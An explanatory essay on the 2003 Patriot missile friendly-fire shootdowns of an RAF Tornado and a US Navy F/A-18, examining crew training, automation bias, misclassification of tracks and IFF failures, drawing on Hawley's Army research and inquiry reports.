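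The same gap existed with the data that crews typed into the computer, such as safe corridors and zones. During the air battle, an evaluator deducted 30 points for an error in any of thirteen data tables, so crews had good reason to copy the values accurately. But Douglas's paper describes soldiers' general knowledge of where such data came from, and of how they affected the battle, as "minimal". A crew could enter every value correctly without being able to tell when one no longer suited the traffic overhead.

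Crews still needed drills, because a crew has to know its procedures by heart when a real ballistic missile is a minute and a half away. Hawley and Mares want every crew to master the routine before it goes on to anything harder. They also cite Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure. Klein found that experts in fast-moving work seldom compare options. They recognise a pattern they have met before, quickly imagine how the response that worked then would turn out this time, and act on it.

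If Patriot operators decide in this way, they learn from training scenarios both which buttons to press and which patterns exist. An operator who has only seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile when a real one was coming has learned that pattern well, but no other pattern for the symbol. Crews who do well in drills may overlook this gap, and so may their commanders. Klein and Linda Pierce coined the word "experiosclerosis" to describe crews who believe they are ready for combat because they are good at routines.

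### Turnover and the cuts after 1991

Operators' experience also matters, and a certificate is a poor guide to it. Biggs, writing about military units in general, notes that two units can hold the same certificate even if one has a specialist with four years' experience and the other has someone on a first deployment. Biggs regards turnover as inevitable, and Hawley and Mares accept that commanders often cannot keep a crew together, describing Army units as "turbulent places" where other demands constantly compete with training. Turnover is a particular problem for Patriot because Table VIII certifies a crew as well as its members, and when one member leaves, the others have to learn to work with someone new.

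Hawley has also said that the Army cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews after the 1991 war. If so, the crews of 2003 had less preparation than those of 1991 for a job that had become harder, because there were more friendly aircraft to avoid and the system was newer and more complicated. The size of the cut is unclear, because the estimates of training time that Hawley and colleagues published cover 2005 and 2006, and there are no matching estimates for 1991. Records of how individual crews performed might have helped, but in 2008 Biggs was still recommending that the Army start keeping certification results in that much detail.

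### Eight months against thirty-one

To find out whether American crews had too little time to learn the job, Hawley and colleagues compared them with Israeli Patriot officers and American en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports.

| Job | Time from start of training to full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
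| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues conclude that the other two organisations keep their trainees in preparation more than three times as long. They add that neither has necessarily found the right length. The gap is large, but part of it comes from the way the careers are arranged. The Israeli minimum is made up as follows:

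4 months of initial training + 4 as a junior assistant + 2 of further training + 7 of officer courses + 12 as a junior officer + 2 of tactics = 31 months

An Israeli officer therefore starts as an enlisted assistant and spends the first ten months learning that job. Counting from the start of the officer courses, training takes 21 months, compared with eight for an American officer. The difference is small for assistants. An Israeli can become a senior assistant after ten months, although it may take up to eighteen, and an American can qualify as an assistant after about nine.

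Israeli operators study only air battle operations, while American soldiers spend more than half of their school course on maintenance. Junior Israeli officers do not serve on crews that respond to real alerts. Fully qualified Israeli officers work in crews of three officers, take regular practical exams and come off alert duty automatically if they fail one. An American officer could be in charge of a control station after eight months, with an enlisted assistant who might have had nine. These differences probably matter as much as the length of training, and the Army could have copied some of the Israeli practices without making its courses longer.

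Air traffic control is a looser comparison. A trainee controller spends four months at an academy, with about two instructors for each student, and then two or three years as an apprentice at a control centre. Both jobs involve watching symbols on a screen and working out what the objects they represent will do next. But controllers never have to decide whether an aircraft is an enemy. They also talk to most of the pilots and handle real traffic every shift, so mistakes are soon noticed, whereas a Patriot operator may go an entire career without seeing a hostile missile outside a simulator.

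Hawley and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that reaching an entry level of expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. At that rate, a trainee who practised for every working hour of eight or nine months would get 1,700 to 1,900 hours, and no trainee practised that much. This supports the case that the American path was too short. It is weak evidence that a longer one would have prevented the shootdowns, because the comparison with Israeli crews includes no error rates and so doesn't show that they are less likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

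More training time would have helped only if crews had spent it on the right things. If each run of the earlier drill with nine missiles and nine friendly aircraft lasted an hour, a crew that spent all 5,000 hours on it would see 45,000 real missiles. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it would also see about 45 friendly aircraft that looked like missiles. The crew would learn that 99.9% of alarms are real, but at the same error rate over Iraq, 82% of alarms would have been false.

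## Why crews trusted the system's classifications

Almost every alarm in drills was real, so crews had good reason to believe what the screen showed. The Army as an institution had less excuse for trusting the system, because its own tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks.

### What the tests had found

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests, in which soldiers use equipment under something like field conditions, exposed misclassified tracks in Patriot's automatic engagement logic. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) He gives no dates or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem was. But he has also written that tests after the 1991 war produced some of the same kinds of incident as the shootdowns of 2003, so the Army had met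 the problem before the invasion.

Later software upgrades fixed only part of the weakness. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways to recognise an aircraft that gives no IFF reply. Meanwhile, operator training and units' tactics and standing procedures did not take the weakness into account. Hawley leaves open whether the developers never told the users about it or the users were told and did little.

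The Army assumed that operators would make up for the classification errors it knew about. Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. A check would have meant showing crews some mislabelled tracks and counting how many they caught, because the reliability of the whole system depends on both parts:

combined error rate = software's error rate × share of its errors that the crew misses

At the earlier illustrative error rate of one friendly flight in 1,000, a crew that catches nine of every ten mistakes lowers the combined rate to one in 10,000, or about four aircraft in 41,000 sorties, while a crew that accepts every label leaves it at one in 1,000, or 41 aircraft. Because the second crew adds no protection, Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

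The findings led nowhere partly for bureaucratic reasons. The Army's specialists in human performance had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and had relied heavily on questionnaires. When a test revealed a problem with how people performed, the Army usually called it an isolated training issue and promised to fix it later. According to Hawley, it never dealt with most of these problems.

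Under Army rules, a programme's manager must write a "get well" plan for a fault in hardware or software, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. For a fault in training, the evaluator could inform the commands in charge of schools and units but believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Hawley saw this happen after a test in 2006. If the same rules applied in the 1990s, relabelling a misclassification problem as a training problem meant sending it to commands that did not have to write a plan to fix it.

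### Confidence after 1991

The 1991 war seemed to justify trust in Patriot's classifications. Crews had fired at Scuds in automatic mode, and the Army believed that they had done well. Critics disputed this, among them Postol, who told a congressional committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. But even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the system wouldn't mistake an aircraft for a missile.

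What had happened to friendly aircraft was better evidence of how reliable the classifications were. Patriot shot none down in 1991, but Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls", which he attributes to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. These reports could have served as a warning, but in his account self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

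Hawley sums up the resulting culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He seems to have taken the phrase from the classified inquiry reports, and it closely matches the firing doctrine that the British inquiry criticised. A crew that must react quickly and engage early has little time to look for mistakes, so it has to trust the system.

Users also continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. This belief would have made a mistake hard to notice, because evidence of the error could seem consistent with the wrong label. An unanswered IFF query leaves an aircraft's identity uncertain, but a crew that saw the target labeled as a missile would expect no answer, because missiles carry no transponder.

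Probably not every crew trusted the system "without question." The reporter Riggs described soldiers telephoning other batteries, and those soldiers clearly had doubts. But a soldier with doubts and a bad phone line could do little about a track due to arrive in seconds. Hawley and colleagues also note that people who distrust an automated aid usually stop using it, whereas Patriot operators must use the system they are given.

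### An early warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automation in command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. He concluded from research on people and automation that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. By his own account, he raised this with the people developing the system and its training, "got nowhere", and wrote a paper to focus the discussion. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. One of the inquiry's lead technical specialists then told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

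That is hard to verify, because the 1992 paper was unpublished. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) issued a later version, *The Human Side of Automation*, but it discusses the inquiries into the shootdowns, so it can't show what the original predicted. Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) is a better guide, since it describes work he did between October 1992 and September 1993. He warned that clumsy automation could cause failures, even catastrophic ones, because operators lose track of the situation and their skills decay. When something abnormal happens, they may be slow to notice it and take too long to decide what to do. He also complained that developers still saw operators as manual controllers with more complex equipment, and that most training followed the same idea.

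In the 1994 report, Hawley correctly identified the weak point, a crew supervising a process it no longer controlled, but the report does not mention shooting down friendly aircraft. One of his worries was nearly the opposite, that badly trained operators would fail to use automated systems to their full potential. He even suggested that good software aids might let the Army train operators for less time.

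Hawley's team also planned to test how operators worked with different kinds and degrees of automation. The team finished a first prototype of a simulator for these experiments, built on a personal computer, in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of money before the experiments could begin.

### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

The subject came up again in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, sent an email asking how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and worried about their "absolute trust in automation". The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley now worked, took on the question as the Patriot Vigilance project.

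The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on it. They read documents from the inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot training and operations. Vane did not want another reconstruction of the two shootdowns. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". The team answered with a causal model, which runs roughly as follows:

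1. Designers automated as much as they could and left the operators whatever remained. They gave little thought to what that remaining job was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, or how reliable the system and crew would be together. The team called this "undisciplined automation".
2. The Army did not face up to the system's classification errors, and its faith in the technology hid them further.
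3. Training rewarded rote drills, and the Army's posting practices put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations and the battalion centres.
4. Crews went to war inclined towards automation bias, which means accepting the machine's recommendation without the checks that the situation calls for.

Hawley stresses that the operator's job changed gradually from manual to supervisory control over some 25 years, as the Army added automation to cope with harder threats. No one redesigned the training or procedures to fit the new job. He warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the Army had taught them to do.

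The model is plausible, but the team's method could not test it. The team worked backwards from two known disasters, for a general who already thought that crews trusted the system too much. Hawley had held a similar view for twelve years. The team had no comparison group, such as crews who had faced the same tracks after different training, and did not count how often crews with ordinary training had rightly overruled the computer. Most American batteries never fired at a friendly aircraft, though all shared much the same design, culture and training. The model can therefore explain why such a mistake was likely somewhere, but not why these particular crews made it.

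Hindsight is less of a problem for the claim that the system misclassified tracks than for the claim that over-trust made crews fire. Operational tests had already produced misclassified tracks before the shootdowns. The claim about over-trust depends much more on interpretation, because a crew that trusts the system blindly and a crew that has doubts but no time to act on them may both fire.

### Letting the system fire, and believing the symbol

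In a Patriot control station, "trust in automation" can mean that a crew leaves the battery in automatic mode and lets the computer launch. It can also mean that the crew keeps the launch decision for itself but sees the symbol for a missile, believes it and fires by hand.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are close together on a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, much like Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto the action, as in automatic mode with a review period. A crew that moves from level six to level five no longer has to trust the computer to fire, but if the crew still believes every symbol on the display, it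 will approve the same launches a few seconds later.

Hawley was already sceptical about semi-automatic mode in 1994. He thought many of the keystrokes and switch actions it required would be better left to the machine, and mainly gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role. He compared them to the log entries that some designers had once required to keep operators alert. Operators can fill in a log without thinking about what it means, and they can press "engage" the same way. In their later work, Hawley and colleagues reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving, so having a person press the button is not enough.

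Training scenarios can teach crews to believe the symbol whichever mode they use. If every missile symbol in a drill is a real missile, checking it never changes the right answer and always takes time. The crew learns that the check is a formality. A simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an idea of how strong the lesson is:

estimated chance that the next alarm is false = (false alarms seen + 1) ÷ (all alarms seen + 2)

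After 98 real alarms and no false ones, the estimated chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100. If the crew then gets its first false alarm during the war, the estimate rises only to 2 in 101, or about 2%. The true figure over Iraq may have been many times higher. Soldiers do not calculate like this, and one frightening mistake may affect them more than the formula predicts. But a long run of accurate alarms can make a false one look like a fluke when it is the first sign that conditions have changed.

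Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alerts, distinguishes "compliance", or acting when an alarm sounds, from "reliance", or taking no precautions while it is silent. He argues that people comply less when false alarms are frequent and rely less on the system when misses are frequent. A drill without false alarms gives a crew no reason to comply less.

### Experiments on automation bias

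Laboratory experiments can vary the automation while keeping the task the same, which the Vigilance project could not do. In work that Hawley and colleagues cite, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman studied how people made decisions in a simulated command and control task. In the version they published in 2007, eighteen participants chose targets with the help of imperfect aids. Some aids only organised the information, while others also recommended what to do. People who received recommendations checked the underlying information less carefully. The researchers also found that the more reliable the automation was, the more harm it did when it failed.

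A missile symbol on a Patriot screen is more like a recommendation than organised information, because it shows a conclusion and the operator has to call up the data behind it. The experiment suggests that operators will check that data less often when the symbol has usually been right.

Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and Michael Ambinder reported in 2005 that people can manage with imperfect automation if someone tells them beforehand what its faults are and what causes them. But they found that an aid less than about 75% reliable was worse than none, and compared it to a "concrete life preserver" that drags down the person who clings to it.

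Where Patriot falls on that scale depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Correct | Total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorties not shot down by Patriot | 40,998 | 41,000 | 99.995% |
| Engagements aimed at real missiles | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| The same, including the launch at a false track | 9 | 12 | 75% |

The table does not prove that crews would have done better without the computer, because none of its measures is quite the one Wickens and his co-authors used, and their threshold came from other tasks. Against ballistic missiles, crews would surely have done worse without it. But the gap between the first row and the other two helps explain their trust. Over a normal shift the system looked almost perfect, and Rovira and her co-authors would expect people to stop checking a system like that. It was much less reliable when it called for a launch, and crews had not received the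 kind of warning about its faults that makes imperfect automation manageable.

A third experiment, run by Leonard Adelman and colleagues in 1993, was closer to the work of Patriot crews. Operators performed a simulated air defence task with an expert system that directed their attention to the tracks it ranked as most important. According to Hawley, they handed more tracks over to the machine and had more time for the urgent ones, but they handled less critical, though still important, situations worse than people working without the aid. Over Iraq, nearly every friendly flight would have looked like a low priority until the system mislabelled it, and by then the crew might have had only seconds to learn what it could have noticed earlier.

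These experiments support the laboratory's argument, but they do not show how large the effect was among Patriot crews. Volunteers in a simulation are not under missile attack, and fear could make a soldier either more careful or quicker to fire. Some of the theory also does not fit Patriot very well. Hawley and colleagues cite an argument by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry that people trust an automated system less when it is a "black box" to them. Much of Patriot's decision logic was hidden from its operators, yet they seem to have trusted it. This suggests that their trust came more from the system's reputation and the Army's doctrine than from understanding how it worked.

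### Too little trust

A crew can also trust the system too little. Hawley's example is a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once. Operators who insist on examining each track may not give the computer enough freedom to respond. If a crew has 15 seconds and needs five to check each missile, it can deal with only three, and a fourth gets through. Iraq never attacked on that scale in 2003, but the Army could not have known that in advance, and future enemies might.

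Telling crews only that the system is sometimes wrong could make them hesitate over a real missile as long as over a false one. John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1992 that people are slow to trust automation again after it fails. When the faults are systematic, trust stays low until operators understand the pattern and learn to work around it, but a general warning gives crews no pattern to learn. Hawley and colleagues write that operators have to walk a fine line between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

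Hawley and colleagues favoured what other researchers call situation-specific trust, in which operators learn where the automation is dependable and where it is suspect, and adjust how much they check. Over Iraq, for example, a crew might have accepted a ballistic missile track from a known launch area but questioned any symbol for an anti-radiation missile, since no Iraqi aircraft were flying. This approach requires the Army to find out where the system fails and tell the crews, and it had done neither adequately before 2003. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could make such distinctions in combat.

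## How the Tornado and the F/A-18 were shot down

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to land. The crew had fired at a symbol that wrongly identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. (Official reports date the loss to 22 March, apparently because they use Greenwich time.) A US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar the next day. On 2 April, two Patriot interceptors shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot.

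### The Tornado's descent

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator. The lead aircraft landed safely (Shukla, *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, 2026). Main began his descent from 23,000 feet (The Times, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, 2004), and the interceptor struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet, according to the Ministry of Defence.

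Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. When the Tornado began its descent, its profile met the broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the software classified it as one, even though Main was keeping to the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. The inquiry board thought that ZG710 might have taken a different route if those procedures had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles.

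Rough geometry shows how broad the criteria must have been. The Times places the Tornado about 16 miles (26 kilometres) from the battery when it was hit. From there, a missile diving at the radar would have to descend at about 12 degrees. If the Tornado took a minute to lose its 5,000 feet while flying at 250 metres a second, it would have been descending at about 6 degrees, and on that line it would have passed nearly three kilometres above the battery. The true length of the descent is not public, so the angles are only illustrative. But a path over a radar and a path into it become easier to tell apart as the object gets closer, which is one reason the wrong label might not have lasted.

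*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) gives an approximate timeline in which the battery detected ZG710 when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, and the system classified it as a missile only when it began to descend. If that is right, an operator who called up the past flight path would have seen an object cruising like an aircraft. But the Ministry of Defence does not say when the radar first picked up the Tornado, so the crew may have had less of the flight path to look at than the timeline implies.

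### No reply to the query

The lead Tornado was presumably following the same procedures, so the clearest known difference between the two aircraft is that ZG710's IFF had failed. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement. Ground staff had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, and a British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission.

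The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause. Some such failures did not set off the cockpit warning. Williams had checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off, either by accident or on purpose. There were procedures for flying home with a broken transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken.

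Identification was also unreliable for other aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on lessons from the war rated electronic identification as having "low reliability" and recommended "procedural methods". In air defence, that generally means judging an aircraft by such things as its route and height. The briefing also listed some "atrophied" air defence skills among the problems. To judge aircraft by their behaviour, a crew has to know what normal traffic looks like, and drills consisting mostly of attacks give it little chance to learn.

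The Patriot crew did query the track, and got no answer. In a drill this would count as a completed check, but it told the crew almost nothing new. The software had already used the lack of a reply in classifying the track as a missile. The value of the extra check depends on this ratio:

strength of the evidence = chance that a missile gives no reply ÷ chance that an aircraft labelled as a missile gives no reply

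A missile never replies, and an aircraft that had given a valid Mode 4 reply would not have received the missile label. Silence was therefore almost certain whether the track was a missile or a mislabeled aircraft, so it should barely have changed the crew's opinion. A crew that takes the silence as confirmation counts it twice, because the label already depended on the lack of a valid reply. A repeated query is worth slightly more if the first one may have failed by chance.

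Mode 1 might have supplied separate evidence that the aircraft was friendly. All the coalition aircraft in Iraq used it, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. The codes could have saved ZG710 only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered on Mode 1 either.

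The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thinks this may have made it harder to obtain the missing codes. The lack of equipment also cut the crew off from the wider air picture. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

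The friendly air traffic was the best evidence that the symbol was wrong, but the crew could see only part of that traffic. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Ministry of Defence says their main job was to protect ground troops. But Shukla and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describe the battery as guarding an airfield. If they are right, the crew had even more reason to expect aircraft to descend nearby.

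### A minute to decide

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Times reports the same figure, but it also says the Tornado was one minute's flying time from the battery when the interceptor struck. That does not fit the newspaper's distance of 26 kilometres. An aircraft would have to fly faster than sound, at about 430 metres a second, to cover that distance in a minute. At 250 metres a second, it would need about 100 seconds. The newspaper may have confused the crew's time to decide with the aircraft's time to arrive.

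NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story about the F/A-18, gives a much shorter time of "less than 10 seconds". The Navy pilot's father was describing the time between his son seeing the launch and the missiles reaching him. That figure does not measure how long either Patriot crew had to decide. The British board's one-minute figure is the one to use for the Tornado.

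Waiting a minute would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The board believed that the software would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. This was partly why it blamed the firing doctrine and the training, which both encouraged crews to fire early. Shukla quotes, without giving a source, a Patriot platoon leader who considered the air battles used in training unrealistic. Too much happened at once, "so all it trains you to do is just react". If other crews trained in the same way, the pace of the drills was a problem as well as their mix of tracks. When a dozen threats are arriving, a pause over one may let another through, so crews learn not to pause. There is no sign in the British account that the crew in Kuwait was dealing with a second attack.

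Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound could cover 26 kilometres in about 40 seconds, destroy the radar and perhaps kill the crew. But the risk of waiting also depended on how likely it was that an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was in the air, and with Iraq's aircraft on the ground that chance was close to zero. The crew had rules for self-defence against such a missile but apparently no guidance on how unlikely one was.

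A person probably ordered the launch, although the Ministry of Defence does not say whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The ministry says that the crew "launched the missile", had a minute to decide, and could have delayed. A British defence source told The Times that the accident involved "human intervention". American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense".

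That is compatible with the Defense Science Board's description of Patriot operations as largely automatic. Hawley mentions a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles while its crew controlled launches at other targets. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had set up their battery this way, switching off automatic mode would not have saved the aircraft, because they would still have seen the symbol, believed it and fired.

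Unnamed Army sources gave the Dallas reporter Riggs a different label for the Tornado, saying that the battery's radar had shown it as a cruise missile (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). Elsewhere in the same story, Riggs writes that both downed aircraft appeared as ballistic missiles. The British board is more reliable on this point because it had witness statements from both countries and worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators. It also had the Tornado's data recorder, which established how the aircraft had flown.

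### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile and knocked out the radar without hurting any soldiers. The Air Force insisted the pilot had not known the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to an article on the website Trench Art. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have taken it for an Iraqi missile site.

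The pilot faced much the same problem as a Patriot crew. The aircraft's equipment had detected a radar, and the pilot had to decide quickly whose it was and whether a launch was imminent. IFF could not help, because it lets a battery query an aircraft but does not let an aircraft query a battery. The lock was not good evidence of an imminent launch either, because Patriot crews routinely tracked friendly aircraft they did not intend to shoot at. The Los Angeles Times describes the battery as preparing to fire, but a lock alone does not establish that.

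After the Tornado was shot down, pilots had reason to fear Patriots. One F-16 pilot quoted by Trench Art complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad that they had one radar fewer. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in the same article, describes pilots trying to break a Patriot's lock by releasing chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and calling airborne radar planes. This may have made identification harder, because the identification software awards points for keeping to a corridor, and an aircraft that swerves out of its corridor or dives to escape a radar is less likely to be classed as friendly.

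Patriot crews and aircrews had both learned to treat ambiguous signals as threats, and each group's precautions could look hostile to the other. An American aircraft fired the only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot during the war, one day after a Patriot crew had fired at what it wrongly took to be such a missile.

### Launchers on standby

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they wanted a "second look" at each target before a battery could fire. The computer could still track targets and prepare engagements in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status. This procedure kept most of the computer's speed against ballistic missiles.

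The effect of that step depended on the engagement mode.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only when an operator orders it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a qualifying target without a further order |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring the launchers to ready is only a preparation, and the decision to fire comes afterwards. In automatic mode, the same order amounts to a decision to fire if a qualifying target is already on the screen. The person giving the order therefore had to remember which mode the batteries were in. Crews had at most ten days, during an invasion, to get used to this arrangement before it failed.

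Crews can set a review period before automatic launches, which might have reduced the danger. Hawley does not say whether the batteries had set one, but the speed of the launch on 2 April suggests that any pause was very short.

### A battalion that already knew about false tracks

The 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, with which Riggs had travelled, was involved in the F/A-18 shootdown. It was better informed about false tracks than most. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait as soldiers watched what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers then told the television team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

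Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen the ghost missiles before they came to Kuwait. The battalion wrote daily reports about them and asked Raytheon for an explanation. Raytheon's on-site trainer tried to reproduce the false tracks for training but could not. The crews therefore had to learn from real traffic how to recognise false tracks, while they were on duty and expecting an attack.

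This experience made some of them more cautious. After the war's first successful interception, on 20 March, a soldier in the control station of a different battery told Riggs's team that at first he had wondered whether the missile was real. But crews' experience with particular false tracks was of limited use against other kinds. Riggs's sources said that the symbol on 2 April did not resemble any that the battalion had previously found to be false.

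The soldiers also expected missiles around the Karbala Gap, a narrow passage on the route to Baghdad, where intelligence officers had warned the battalion of heavy attacks with chemical warheads. The battalion's Echo Battery had moved into Iraq with the ground forces and was now close to the fighting.

### Two batteries agree

Lieutenant Nathan White took off that night from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18C. He knew about the Tornado. He emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", and in his last message home he described the crowded "airborne highways" that kept aircraft apart, according to UPI (2003). More than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq each day. Shortly after midnight, his F/A-18 and another were near Karbala, returning to the ship.

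According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises the public version of Central Command's investigation, one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's Information and Coordination Central. The centre designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit under its protection. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile.

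Riggs gives a similar account and identifies the threatened battery as Echo. Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery's position, and a symbol indicating that several batteries were tracking the target. This looked like good evidence of a real missile compared with the lone ghosts the battalion had seen earlier.

How good it was depends on whether the two batteries could make the same mistake for the same reason. Take the earlier illustration, in which the system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, so that the war produces nine real alarms and 41 false ones. If every real missile appears at both batteries, then

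chance that a missile reported by both is real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41 × chance that the second battery repeats the first one's mistake)

| Chance that the second battery repeats the mistake | Chance that the missile is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 99.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 31% |
| Certain | 18% |

Two matching reports are almost conclusive if their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing when one cause misleads both batteries. The batteries' errors were probably far from independent, because both were tracking the same aircraft with the same type of radar through the same interference. The centre's agreement added still less, because the centre has no radar and relied on the batteries' tracks.

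The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units. Echo, the battery that shot down White's F/A-18, was in contact with the battalion and another battery, but this reinforced its mistake. A wider air picture would have helped Echo only if it had included evidence from outside the Patriot network, such as Navy or Air Force data on the position of White's flight. A drill in which only genuine missiles appear on several screens would also have taught crews to treat agreement between screens as proof that a missile was real.

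### An order to get ready

The tactical director, who ran the battalion's air battle, then gave the order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. When the launchers came off standby, the system fired. White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft.

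The Washington Post writes that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's report, as quoted in the NBC repost, fits Hawley's account better. According to the report, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and soldiers violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". Central Command did not publish the details of the violation. The wording about procedures suggests that changing the launchers' status required steps that someone skipped, which would fit a misunderstood order. It does not show whether crews had practised the procedure or commanders had introduced it after the Tornado was shot down.

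According to Riggs's sources, an operator could have pressed a tab for additional track data and seen whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. The standby procedure was supposed to give crews time for this check, but the order to bring the launchers to ready came first. A crew that had practised reading the data before touching the launchers might have checked in time.

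The second F/A-18's symbol also changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. About 100 miles south of Echo, the crew of Alpha Battery received an order to launch but held off while its officers examined the flight data. The aircraft returned safely to the carrier. If Riggs's sources are right, two crews in one battalion, with the same equipment and presumably similar training, responded differently to similar alarms on the same night. Alpha was farther from the supposed threat, so its officers had more time and probably less fear, but they also chose to use that time to check the data.

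Echo's crew thought they had destroyed a missile, and at first they celebrated. The next day their screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. They had lost contact with the battalion centre, and the rules allowed them to fire without its approval. They held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. One disaster had changed the crew's response much faster than a statistical rule based on a long run of correct alarms would predict. Their distrust could also have made them ignore a real missile.

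### A mislabelled aircraft or a missile that did not exist

Central Command's summary does not explain how White's aircraft came to look like a missile. When Central Command first acknowledged the probable shootdown in April 2003, it said that the battery had locked on to the Hornet, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. Its later report describes operators mistaking the aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the system had "misclassified" the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. All these descriptions imply that the radar was tracking a real aircraft that was misidentified as a missile.

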